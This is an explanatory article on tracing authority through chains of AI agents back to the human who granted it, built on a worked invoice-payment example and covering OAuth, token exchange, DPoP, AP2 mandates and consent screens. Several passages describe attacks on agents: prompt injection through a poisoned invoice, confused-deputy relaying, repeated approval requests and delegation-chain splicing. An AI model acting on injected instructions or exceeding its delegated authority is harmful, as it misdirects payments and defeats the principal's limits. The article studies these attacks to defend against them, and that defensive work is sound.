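# Tracing authority in multi-agent systems back to the human who granted it

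## What a service needs to know when a sub-agent makes a request

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software) divide a task. A person gives permission to one agent, which passes some of it on to a second, which may call on a third. Tracing authority means establishing which person allowed the last agent's action and within what limits. The methods combine cryptographic signatures with ideas from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with what each program may do to each resource. Many of those ideas are decades old. The newer difficulty is that several programs, each steered by a language model, now stand between the person and the action.

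For example, Dana, who works in a company's accounts department, authorizes an orchestrating agent, which plans and divides up the work, to pay approved invoices from suppliers A, B and C until 17:00, with limits of €2,000 per payment and €5,000 in total. The orchestrator hands the payments to a payment agent, which passes them individually to an executor, an agent whose only job is to call the bank's API. At 15:20 the bank receives a request from the executor to pay €1,800 to supplier B. Dana has never dealt with the executor and may not know it exists.

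Dana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. The signed record of what she authorized is the root grant, and each limit in it, such as the list of payees, is a constraint. Authority passes in three hops, from Dana to the orchestrator, then to the payment agent, then to the executor. The delegation chain is the ordered series of signed tokens or records that documents those hops. The verifier is the component at the bank that checks the chain and allows or refuses the payment.

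### Five questions in one

The central question for any service is whether this agent may perform this action for this party at this time, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. That question has several parts, and a credential can settle one while leaving the others open.

The bank must authenticate the caller to confirm that it is really the executor. It must also establish whom the executor is acting for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, treats that link separately from the limits on what an agent may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about authentication, that recognizing an agent does not establish that it may perform a particular action for a particular person. So the bank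 also needs the terms of the authority, which here are three payees, two amounts and a deadline. Because Dana dealt only with the orchestrator, the executor must also show the path by which her authority reached it.

Then the bank must compare the request with the terms. Supplier B is on the list, €1,800 is under €2,000, and 15:20 is before 17:00. The overall limit is harder to check. If the agents have already paid out €3,500, this payment exceeds the €5,000 limit even though nothing in the request looks wrong, so someone has to keep a running total. The "approved" condition is harder still, because the bank cannot see the company's invoice records. It can enforce that condition only if someone supplies evidence of approval that it can check.

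### Dana's own token, or a shared account

The quickest way to get the payment through is to give the executor the access token that Dana's own banking session uses. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues; RFC 8693, a Proposed Standard since January 2020) defines this as impersonation, in which one party becomes indistinguishable from another within the rights that the token covers. The bank correctly identifies Dana as the person the request is made for, but it also wrongly identifies her as the caller, so it can't see the path the request took through the agents. If Dana's job lets her pay any supplier up to €50,000, the executor can do the same, because her €2,000 ceiling exists only in the instructions she typed for the orchestrator.

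The problems continue after the payment. South notes that services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, so an investigator cannot tell from the log which of them made it. Dana also cannot cut off the executor alone, because revoking the token stops everything that relies on it, including her own session.

Impersonation doesn't have to involve excessive authority. Jones and colleagues allow for an impersonation token with a narrow scope, a short life or a single use. A token in Dana's name that permitted only one payment of €1,800 to supplier B would preserve her limits but still hide which agent made the payment. In practice, impersonation tends to both hide the agent and give it too much authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) equates impersonation with the broadest form of delegation it describes, in which the agent acts for a person without any constraint.

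In delegation in the strict sense, the executor keeps its own identity and the token identifies both parties. Dana is the subject, and the executor is listed in an actor claim, a field that can also hold nested entries for the agents before it.

A shared service account instead hides the human behind the request. Suppose the company has set up one credential, "payments-service", for all the software in its accounts department. The bank learns which system is calling, but not which agent, and it learns nothing about Dana. The account also needs every permission that any of its users might need. If a colleague's agent must be able to pay €40,000 to supplier D, the executor can make the same payment while it is working for Dana.

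*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues against both extremes. An agent that inherits the human's full authority violates least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires, while an agent confined to its own service identity may be unable to finish the work. The paper instead proposes making the human's authorization necessary but not sufficient. The bank would then allow the payment only if Dana's grant covers it and the executor is itself entitled to use the payment interface.

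Even so, shared credentials seem to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) repeats figures from an earlier source: 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that stand for an account. The figures are second-hand, so they are best treated as rough.

### Hashes, signatures and signed tokens

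Carrying Dana's grant to the bank intact requires two cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns any document into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The same document always produces the same digest, and changing even a comma produces a different one. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second document with the same digest.

The signer creates a digital signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone who controls the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the contents are true or that the signer had any right to promise them. An executor could write itself an unlimited grant and sign it, and the signature would be valid. The verifier therefore needs a trust anchor, a public key that the bank has configured it to accept as the source of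 root grants.

Hashes and signatures together can link records into a chain. When an agent holding one token (the parent) passes authority on through a new token (the child), the child's signed text can include a hash of the parent, called the parent hash. Nobody can then attach the child to a parent that grants more authority without invalidating the child's signature.

The usual container is the JSON Web Token (JWT), defined in RFC 7519, a Proposed Standard (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015). JSON is a text format that pairs names with values. A signed JWT has three parts separated by full stops: a header that identifies the signature method, a set of statements called claims, and the signature. The encoding lets the token be sent over the web but does not hide its contents, so anyone who obtains a signed JWT can read it. Registered claims include "iss" for the issuer, "sub" for the subject,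 "aud" for the intended recipient (the audience), "exp" for the expiry time and "jti" for a unique identifier. A token for Dana's job might have Dana as its subject, the bank as its audience and 17:00 as its expiry. A recipient not named in the audience claim must reject the token.

The 2015 specification defines no claim for a list of payees or a maximum amount, so designers have to add their own. However, recipients must ignore claims they do not understand unless an application requires otherwise. A bank whose software did not recognize a custom "max_amount" claim could therefore verify the signature, skip the limit and pay out €20,000. Signing the token protects the constraint from alteration, but the two sides still have to agree that the verifier will enforce it.

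### What OAuth supplies

OAuth 2.0 is the common framework for letting one program use another service on a person's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines it. That document is RFC 6749, a standards-track document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF publishes its finished specifications as RFCs. Most of the formats proposed for delegation chains are still Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit and that lapse after six months unless their authors renew them.

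Hardt starts with the practice that OAuth replaced, in which people gave applications their passwords. The applications stored the passwords, gained far more access than they needed, and kept it until the owner changed the password, which cut off every other application too. OAuth separates the roles. The resource owner can grant access, the client requests it, and the resource server holds the resource. The authorization server authenticates the owner, obtains her approval and issues the client an access token with a particular scope and lifetime. Hardt's example is a printing service that collects a customer's photographs from a storage site without learning her password. In the payment case, Dana is the resource owner, the orchestrator is the client and the bank's interface is the resource server.

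A scope is a list of short text labels. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012; RFC 6750) explains that each authorization server defines its own permitted labels and that no central registry exists. A label such as "payments:write" conveys a category of action, but it has no generally understood meaning that would limit payments to "suppliers A, B and C, up to €2,000 each".

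Hardt's basic flow also has a single client between the owner and the resource, while Dana's job has three agents. South judges that existing OAuth practice works well when one agent uses several tools inside one organization. Once agents delegate to other agents, the service at the end has to cryptographically verify the whole path back to the user, not just the last agent's identity. At each hop, an agent can get the next token from an authorization server or make a narrower token itself, offline.

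### Copies, thieves and holder keys

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving control of a cryptographic key. They note that an attacker may reuse a token that has already been presented, or take a token meant for one server to another. Multi-agent systems create more opportunities for such abuse, since a copy can leak from any agent that handles a bearer token and any log that records it.

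Proof of possession makes a copied token useless by itself. The token identifies a public key, and whoever presents the token must produce a fresh signature with the matching private key. The best-known version for OAuth is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449, a Proposed Standard of September 2023). The client first proves control of a key pair to the authorization server, which binds the access token to the public key. With every later request, the client sends a signed JWT containing the HTTP method, the address of the service without its query part, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. If the server has supplied an unpredictable value, called a nonce, the client includes that too. The service checks that the key in the proof matches the key in the token and that the hash matches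 the token presented.

The signature covers the method and address of the request but not its body, where a payment interface would normally expect the payee and amount. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the message's integrity, although they allow extensions that sign more. A faulty or hostile component that handles the request after the bank's gateway has decrypted it could replace supplier B with another payee without invalidating the proof.

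### The confused deputy

Even an authenticated caller can do harm with legitimate permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and had permission to write to any file there, so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

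The code was correct when it was written. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the company, and no way to indicate which one applied to a given write. Checking file names would not have helped, since SYSX held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but they soon met programs that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both designates a resource and authorizes its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

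An executor running on the "payments-service" account is in the same position as the compiler. Other agents supply the payee and the amount, and the account supplies the authority, so an agent that cannot pay anyone can ask the executor to do it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this pattern: an agent without a permission sends a request to one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. In a variant, the agent without permission launches a new agent to do the job. If each request must instead arrive with a token for that payment, derived from Dana's grant, the request again carries designation and authority together, much as Hardy wanted. The comparison is imperfect because an operating system can guard its capabilities, whereas a token is ordinary data that anyone can copy, which is why a holder key is needed.

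In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a line in an invoice from supplier C that asks for payment to a new account. The attack works because language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. He regards the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Dana's chain could be one such safeguard. It will not stop the payment agent from following the invoice's instruction, but the bank can refuse to pay the new account if her grant lists account numbers, not just suppliers' names.

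Surapani and colleagues separate the delegation chain, which records only who passed authority to whom, from the record of where the content behind an action came from.

### Properties of a sound chain

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a demanding standard, that an agent must be unable to exceed its delegated authority even when an attacker controls everything its model produces. The paper derives eight requirements from this standard and finds that three widely used agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, meet none of them by default. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this area, and none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the finding is mainly a warning to developers who assume that authorization is already handled. In the paper's simulation, a compromised sub-agent with a broad bearer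 token could reach all 8,100 available actions, compared with an average of 1.5 when its token was limited to its task. That gap follows almost directly from the set-up, but it shows how much the harm a compromised sub-agent can do depends on the credential it holds.

Three of the eight requirements (key rotation, audit records and decisions made outside the model) concern the systems around a chain. The rest require five properties of the chain itself.

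1. The root is genuine. Dana, or an authorization server acting on her approval, signed the original grant, and the bank can check that signature against a trust anchor. Without this, the executor's self-written grant is as good as hers.

2. The links are authentic. At every hop the party entitled to pass on the authority, or an authorization server acting for it, signed the handover, and each child token belongs to one parent only. Otherwise an attacker could take a token from a colleague's chain and attach it to Dana's.

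3. No hop widens the authority. If the payment agent holds €3,000 of the budget, it cannot give the executor €4,000. A list of names does not secure this. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes, recording a delegation chain is different from narrowing it, and an impeccable record of all three hops could accompany Dana's full authority at every one of them.

4. The authority has a bounded life. Every token expires by 17:00, none outlasts its parent, and Dana can end the arrangement sooner. Designers have to build this in: under the token exchange standard, Jones and colleagues note, an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and passing on a revocation is left to each implementation.

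5. The presenter is the intended holder. The executor proves control of the key that its token names, so a thief with only a copy gets nothing. The protection is as strong as the executor's hold on its own identity. When Dantuluri and Sundi let an attacker present the victim's workload identity along with the stolen token, the token worked.

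## Capturing the human's grant

When the bank checks a root grant against its trust anchor, it learns which key signed it. That signature is evidence of Dana's decision only if nobody could have obtained it without her and she saw the terms before agreeing to them. Systems differ widely in how much of this they can show afterwards, partly because they record different human acts.

### Logging in, consenting and approving a task

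At 09:02 Dana logs in to her company's agent software. The login record shows that someone who could pass her identity check opened a session. It contains nothing about invoices, so in a dispute over the €1,800 it would show only that someone used her account that day.

Some weeks earlier, Dana connected the software to the bank, and the bank's authorization server showed her a prompt to allow or deny payments by the orchestrator from the company account. She clicked "allow" and so consented to a scope, usually for as long as the connection lasts. A scope covers only a category of action, so the record of her consent cannot show that she chose supplier B.

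Approving a task means agreeing to particular terms. At 14:00 Dana sees the three suppliers with their account numbers, the two limits and the 17:00 deadline, and accepts them. The bank can now compare a request with the terms she accepted. Approving a single payment of €1,800 to supplier B for one numbered invoice would be even better evidence of her decision, but it would leave the agents little to do on their own.

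Consent to a scope can easily be mistaken for approval of a task. The W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes of 7 April 2026 record a demonstration by Dylan Hobbs of the identity company Vouched. It used MCP-I, a proposed identity layer for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. The agent could search for a hammer freely, but when it called the checkout tool, the server blocked the call and returned a link to a consent screen. Hobbs said the screen listed the agent, the tool and the scopes. His approval created a signed delegation credential, and the second call went through. He explained that the agent can reuse the delegation within the same connection. The attempt to buy a hammer prompted the request, but the approval covered the checkout tool, so the credential is weak evidence that anyone agreed to buy a hammer.

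### Who signs the root

Three kinds of key could sign Dana's grant, and a different party could abuse each one.

| Signer | Who could forge Dana's grant | What the bank can check by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | The server's operator, a thief with its signing key, or someone who takes over Dana's account | The server states that Dana consented to these terms |
| Application's issuing key | The application's provider, a thief with the key, or an agent that can reach it | The application states that Dana approved these terms |
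| Key on Dana's device | Someone who can unlock the device, malware that tricks her into signing, or an issuer that certifies another key as hers | A key certified as Dana's signed these terms |

A server-signed grant contains the server's statement about Dana but not her signature. If she later denies agreeing, the bank can check only the server's records. If the bank runs the server, those records may satisfy it, but Dana's employer would have to trust the bank that they are accurate.

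Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an application sign under the "trusted agent provider" model. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, this spares users from obtaining a credential in advance, but every verifier then has to decide which providers to trust. The provider must also prevent the agent from reaching the signing key or using it without the approval screen, because otherwise the agent could write its own grants. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works with AP2, requires a shopping platform that follows this model to publish at least one signing key (version of 8 April 2026). A merchant can then check which platform signed, but not whether the platform asked a person for approval.

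A device key prevents the server and the application from fabricating Dana's agreement. The key might be a passkey, a key pair that a phone, computer or password manager unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. It might instead sit in a wallet, an app that stores signed credentials, such as a bank's statement that a certain key belongs to Dana. The verifier still has to trust the issuer that certified the key. In AP2's wallet model, it also trusts that issuer to ensure that the wallet asks the user properly before signing.

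Passkeys are also limited by what the device displays. In an ordinary login, the device signs an unpredictable challenge from the website, and its prompt shows the site's name but not a list of payees. A developer can put a hash of the grant into the challenge, but Dana still has to trust the page that displayed the terms.

A delegation chain can also be cryptographically complete without a person at its start. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) defines tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow offline. It is an individual Internet-Draft, version -01 of 15 June 2026, and expires on 17 December unless renewed. Its root token has no subject claim, and the draft identifies the holder only by a key. Niyikiza omits the claim because the format could not stop a delegating party from writing any name there. In the draft's sample request, the agent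 obtains the root token with its own client credentials, so no person is involved.

The issuer should check that the requester is entitled to the authority, but Niyikiza leaves the method to each deployment. With such a chain, the bank could prove that €1,800 is within a €2,000 limit, but not that Dana set the limit. Her company would have to supply evidence of that, either with its own consent record or with a format such as the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which starts from the human's authorization.

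### A grant that a server issues

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) does bring the person into the exchange. It too is an individual Internet-Draft, version -00, dated 28 July 2026 and expiring on 29 January 2027. It places a "delegation server" between agents and the services they use. Dana would grant authority as follows.

1. Dana connects her bank account to the delegation server through ordinary OAuth. The server stores the bank's token in a vault that agents cannot read, and Dana sets policies for what agents may obtain without asking her.

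2. The orchestrator creates a key pair when it starts and derives its identifier from the public key. It needs no prior registration. It authenticates with a signed JWT that lasts at most five minutes.

3. The orchestrator requests a capability, a structured statement of the operation, the resource and any constraints. Here it asks to pay three named accounts, up to €2,000 at a time, until 17:00.

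4. The request exceeds Dana's policies, so the server contacts her phone, and she approves.

5. The server stores a consent record with Dana's identifier, the agent's identifier, the capabilities, the time of the grant, its expiry and the delegation chain as it stood. It must keep the record for at least 90 days.

6. The server signs a delegation token with Dana as the subject and the orchestrator in the actor claim. The token also contains the capabilities, a fingerprint of the orchestrator's key and the identifier of the consent record. Sweeney recommends a life of 15 minutes and allows no more than an hour, so the orchestrator will need several tokens to work until 17:00.

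The fourth step adapts Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which the OpenID Foundation published in 2021. In the usual OAuth flow, the application sends the user's browser to the authorization server. That doesn't work if Dana is in a meeting while the orchestrator runs in a data centre. With CIBA, the application contacts the server directly and identifies Dana, and the server sends an approval request to a device she registered earlier. The application then polls for the answer or waits for a notification. Sweeney notes that CIBA has no profile for agents yet, and that how it combines with DPoP, the proof-of-possession method for OAuth, is underspecified.

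Most of the evidence stays at the delegation server. To make a payment, the orchestrator presents its token to the server, which calls the bank with the credential from the vault. The bank receives only Dana's ordinary token, so it can't tell which agent asked or what limits she set. Sweeney treats direct support by the receiving service as a future option. An auditor can follow the identifier in the orchestrator's token to the consent record, but only if the server's operator cooperates, and a dishonest operator could write a record of consent that Dana never gave.

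The draft's list of what a consent record must contain also doesn't include the text shown on Dana's phone. An auditor could learn that she granted a capability with a €2,000 limit, but not whether her screen displayed the limit. Her approval also isn't tied to a particular language model. The server must ask her again if the agent wants broader powers, the grant expires, the agent's declared operator changes or a security event prompts a review. It doesn't have to ask when the operator replaces the model, and Sweeney acknowledges that the credential stays valid in that case.

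### A grant that Dana signs

Payment schemes have developed user-signed grants in some detail, since disputes over who authorized a purchase require evidence. AP2 calls such a grant a mandate. Its roadmap limited version 0.1 to purchases with the user present, but the current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases made while the user is away. Standardization continues in working groups of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

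Each purchase involves two mandates. The merchant checks a checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The payment side (a wallet or other credential provider, the card network and the payment processor) checks a payment mandate, which covers the money. Both mandates use SD-JWT, a signed token format that lets the holder reveal only some of the contents, so supplier B doesn't have to learn that Dana also buys from A and C.

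In AP2, if Dana is present, the merchant signs the final checkout, and she approves and signs closed mandates, which cover exactly that purchase. If she plans to be away, she signs open mandates, which contain constraints instead of a finished purchase. Suppose supplier B accepts AP2 and Dana has to leave at 14:00.

1. The orchestrator drafts the open mandates and repeats back to Dana what it understands her to want.

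2. A "trusted surface" displays the draft. This has to be ordinary deterministic software with no language model in it. Dana confirms with a fingerprint or another check of her identity.

3. The trusted surface signs both mandates. They include the orchestrator's public key, so no other agent can use them, and the payment mandate includes a hash of the checkout mandate. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

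4. After Dana has left, supplier B prepares and signs a checkout for €1,800. The orchestrator signs closed mandates for it with its own key, adding hashes that tie them to the open ones.

5. The credential provider and supplier B each receive the open and closed versions of the mandate meant for them, and compare the purchase with Dana's constraints. A constraint that they don't recognize counts as a failure.

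6. The supplier and the payment processor return signed receipts, which the parties can later use as evidence together with the mandates.

If a verifier cannot determine whether a purchase meets the constraints, it can return an error that requires Dana to come back and approve the closed mandates herself. A merchant can also require this if her request was too vague to fulfil safely.

AP2's flow descriptions refer to the signing key as the user's throughout, but under the trusted agent provider model the key belongs to the provider. The bank would therefore have to know which model applied before treating a "user-signed" mandate as Dana's own signature. Version 0.2 of AP2 also does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. Dana's mandate can authorize the orchestrator, but the specification does not define how the orchestrator would pass the mandate on to the payment agent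 or the executor.

Mastercard and Google introduced a related specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, which Mastercard maintains. It is a version 0.1 draft that also uses SD-JWT, in layers. The user signs with a key on her device. In immediate mode she signs for a purchase she has seen, and in autonomous mode she signs limits for the agent to work within after she has left. The FIDO Alliance describes the result as one record of the consumer's verified identity, her instructions and the transaction, with a biometric step before the agent can buy. That step is good evidence that the phone's owner was present, but it doesn't show how well she understood the instructions.

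Mastercard intends the format to work across wallets and rival payment networks, but the wider card system is further behind. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for feedback. The framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorized, information they do not routinely exchange today (*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, PYMNTS, 2026). Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wrote in September that it remained unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it (*Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, World Economic Forum, 2026).

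### From a sentence to limits

Dana typed "pay the approved invoices" rather than a list of constraints, so something had to translate her instruction into terms a verifier can check.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) is an early proposal for this step. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, with credentials for agents. One token identifies the user and another describes the agent. A third, the delegation token, connects the two and states what the agent may do. South and colleagues propose translating the user's natural-language instruction into access-control settings that people can inspect. These settings, rather than the instruction itself, would determine what the agent can access. They do not test how reliably software can do this translation.

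The word "approved" shows the difficulty. The software could replace it with a list of the invoices that the accounts system shows as approved at 14:00, with their account numbers and amounts. The bank can check a payment against this list, but an invoice approved at 14:30 has to wait until Dana acts again. The grant could instead require a signed statement from the accounts system for each invoice. That would cover the later invoice, but the bank would have to trust a second key and understand a second document.

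AP2 requires anyone who adds a type of constraint to define a unique name, a data structure and an algorithm for evaluating it. This requirement is a useful test for vague phrases. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit passes easily, but "near" fails until someone lists the acceptable seats.

Even a numeric limit does not fit every format. AP2 has a budget constraint that could hold Dana's €5,000 total. This constraint works with a recurrence constraint, which lets the agent reuse one payment mandate, and requires a running total of earlier payments. Sweeney's sample capability has no budget but does include a maximum number of calls. A limit of two calls of up to €2,000 each would keep the agents under €5,000, but it would also block a third invoice for €50. Niyikiza's core constraints can limit the payee and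 the amount of each payment but not the total, and the draft does not limit the number of calls.

AP2 is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. The budget constraint takes a decimal number and does not mention cents. Dana's mandate would presumably list the payment limit as 200000 and the budget as 5000.00. A verifier that misread the first number as euros would allow payments of up to a hundred times the limit.

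In AP2 the agent drafts the constraints, and the documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. An invoice containing malicious instructions could therefore lead the orchestrator to add a fourth payee to the constraints before Dana signs them, and she would have to notice the addition on the approval screen.

### What the screen has to show

Dana needs to see which agent is asking and who operates it, which account the money will leave, and the payees' names and account numbers. She also needs to see both limits, the deadline, and whether the orchestrator may pass the authority on. If the agents will pay without asking her again, the screen should show that too.

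The display also has to match what the device signs. In AP2's worked example for wallets, the agent sends the wallet one object to display, which includes the amount "USD 150.00", and a separate object to sign, in which the amount is 15000 cents. These amounts agree, but if a wallet didn't compare the two objects, a hostile agent could show $150 and obtain authority for $1,500.

Two Internet-Drafts try to close such gaps. *OASNT* (July 2026) would have secure hardware in Dana's phone sign a digest of the action together with a digest of the text the phone displayed. The signed token would also include the phone's own assessment of whether its software was intact. According to the draft, without this link between action and text, an incident review cannot establish what the approver read. *EP Authorization Receipts* (August 2026) ties each approval to one exact action. The approver holds the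 signing key and must pass an identity check before using it. With either kind of receipt, Dana's company could answer questions that Sweeney's minimum consent record leaves open, although a digest of the displayed text proves only that the text was on the screen.

### Too many approvals

If a signed approval of one payment is better evidence than an approval of a whole task, the company might ask Dana to approve every payment, but people stop reading the requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permission screen when they installed an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The screens stood between users and an app they already wanted, so the percentages may not apply to an accounts department.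 They are still a reason to doubt that a recorded tap proves somebody considered the terms.

Attackers can also wear people down with repeated approval requests. According to Uber, in September 2022 an attacker with a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. CIBA could allow a similar attack because the agent starts the request. An orchestrator manipulated by a poisoned invoice could keep asking until Dana gave in, and Sweeney's consent rules don't limit how often it may ask. A delegation server could set a limit and refuse to repeat a request that she has just declined.

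It is probably better for Dana to approve one bounded task carefully and then be asked only about exceptions. Sweeney's policies and AP2's open mandates both allow this. Payments that fit the list go through without her, and her phone rings when supplier C's invoice gives a new account number. Every payment that afternoon then depends on what she read at 14:00, so the screen should show the total limit and the deadline most prominently.

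## Passing authority through an authorization server

After Dana's approval at 14:00, the orchestrator holds a token, but the payment agent and the executor do not. One way to give them tokens is to involve the authorization server in every handover. An agent that needs authority sends the server the token it has received and evidence of its own identity, and the server signs a new token. The usual protocol for this is the token exchange standard, RFC 8693. Jones and colleagues wrote it with chains of ordinary web services in mind, and some of its gaps matter more when the services are agents.

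### Two exchanges for one payment

Suppose Dana's company runs the authorization server, and the bank accepts that server's signing key as a trust anchor. The orchestrator's token, once decoded, contains the following claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://login.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:write",
  "exp": 1796400000,
  "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
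}
```

The "exp" value is 17:00, written as seconds since the start of 1970. The audience is the authorization server because the agents will use this token only to obtain other tokens. The orchestrator sends the token to the payment agent along with the invoices, and the payment agent exchanges it for another.

1. The payment agent authenticates to the server and submits two tokens. The subject token represents the party on whose behalf the agent is asking. Here it is the token from the orchestrator, whose subject is Dana. The actor token represents the party that will act, so it is a signed statement of the payment agent's own identity.

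2. The payment agent can also name the service where it will use the new token and the scope it wants.

3. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy.

4. The server issues a token that still has Dana as its subject but now has the payment agent as the current actor, with the orchestrator nested inside.

The payment agent passes this token to the executor, which repeats the steps with its own identity token and asks for a token it can use at the bank. The server replies:

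```json
{
  "access_token": "eyJhbGciOi...",
  "expires_in": 300,
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "issued_token_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"
}
```

The long string in "access_token" is the new token, which lasts five minutes. Decoded, it contains:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://api.bank.example",
  "scope": "payments:write",
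  "exp": 1796394240,
  "act": {
    "sub": "executor",
    "act": {
      "sub": "payment-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the agent making the request, and the most deeply nested one is the earliest. The bank can therefore read the whole path from Dana to the executor, but section 4.1 of the RFC requires it to base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors "are informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". A bank that complied with the RFC could not refuse the payment because it distrusted the payment agent. The authorization server would have to refuse the exchange instead.

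The nested entries only identify agents, and the RFC defines no meaning for expiry times or audiences inside an actor claim. The bank therefore can't tell whether the orchestrator held wider authority than the executor does. It also can't reliably count the handovers, because the same agent may be listed more than once for a single handover. Binula, a developer implementing the RFC, reported to the OAuth mailing list that an agent's name appeared twice when it exchanged its own token again to reach a different service. The RFC does not specify whether a server should keep or merge such duplicates.

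Jones and colleagues leave several other decisions to the server. The actor token is optional, and without one the result is impersonation, in which the new token would identify only Dana and not the executor. Even when an agent supplies an actor token, the server may omit the agent from the new token. The RFC suggests limiting scope and lifetime to prevent abuse, but it doesn't require a new token to be narrower than the old one. In its delegation example, the new token expires about 59 minutes after the subject token. An authorization server for Dana's task would need a stricter rule, because otherwise the executor could still be paying invoices at 17:59.

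### Two valid tokens and a doubtful chain

The server checks that the subject token and the actor token are each valid, but RFC 8693 doesn't require it to check that the two belong together. In February 2026 Chiradeep Chhaya reported this gap to the OAuth mailing list in *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*.

In Chhaya's example, Alice has authorized Agent-X, which normally hands work to Agent-Y. Bob has separately authorized Agent-M, which hands work to Agent-N. Agent-X is malicious or an attacker has taken it over. It sends the authorization server Alice's token as the subject token and Agent-N's credential as the actor token. Both are genuine, so the server signs a token with Alice as the subject, Agent-N as the current actor and Agent-X as the previous actor. Agent-X could have copied Agent-N's credential from a log or from shared infrastructure. Agent-N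 could also have logged in to the server normally and given Agent-X its credential.

In Dana's company, Agent-X might be the payment agent and Agent-N her colleague's travel-booking agent. The server would sign a token that lets Agent-N make payments for Dana.

Chhaya lists five conditions for the attack:

- The system uses nested actor claims for chains of more than one hop.
- A compromised or malicious intermediary takes part in several chains.
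- That intermediary can submit a subject token and an actor token from different contexts.
- The server does not check that the two belong to the same delegation.
- Someone uses the history for more than plain logging, for instance to assign blame in an audit or to decide how far to trust a request.

Requiring the intermediary to take part in several chains is stricter than the example needs, because Agent-X belongs only to Alice's chain and a cooperative Agent-N is enough.

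Chhaya calls the result a chain that never occurred, but whether that is true depends on how Agent-X got the credential. Suppose Agent-N gave Agent-X the credential and then used the new token. Agent-X held Alice's authority and did pass it to Agent-N, so the token's history is accurate, and an investigator who read the log would find the right agents. The problem is that neither Alice nor any policy approved that transfer of authority.

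If Agent-X stole the credential, the history is false. Agent-N received nothing, yet the log lists it as the agent that acted, and Agent-X gains any privileges that the service reserves for Agent-N. The server could prevent this by requiring a fresh signature with Agent-N's private key before accepting Agent-N's credential.

Agent-X cannot rearrange the older part of the chain in either case. The nested entries have no signatures of their own, but the server signs the whole token, so editing any entry would invalidate the token. Chhaya's summary describes an attacker recombining steps from several tokens, but Agent-X can choose only which two tokens to submit, and each such choice affects one new link. A false link can still spread, because the server copies it into the history of every later token, and a server in another organization may do the same.

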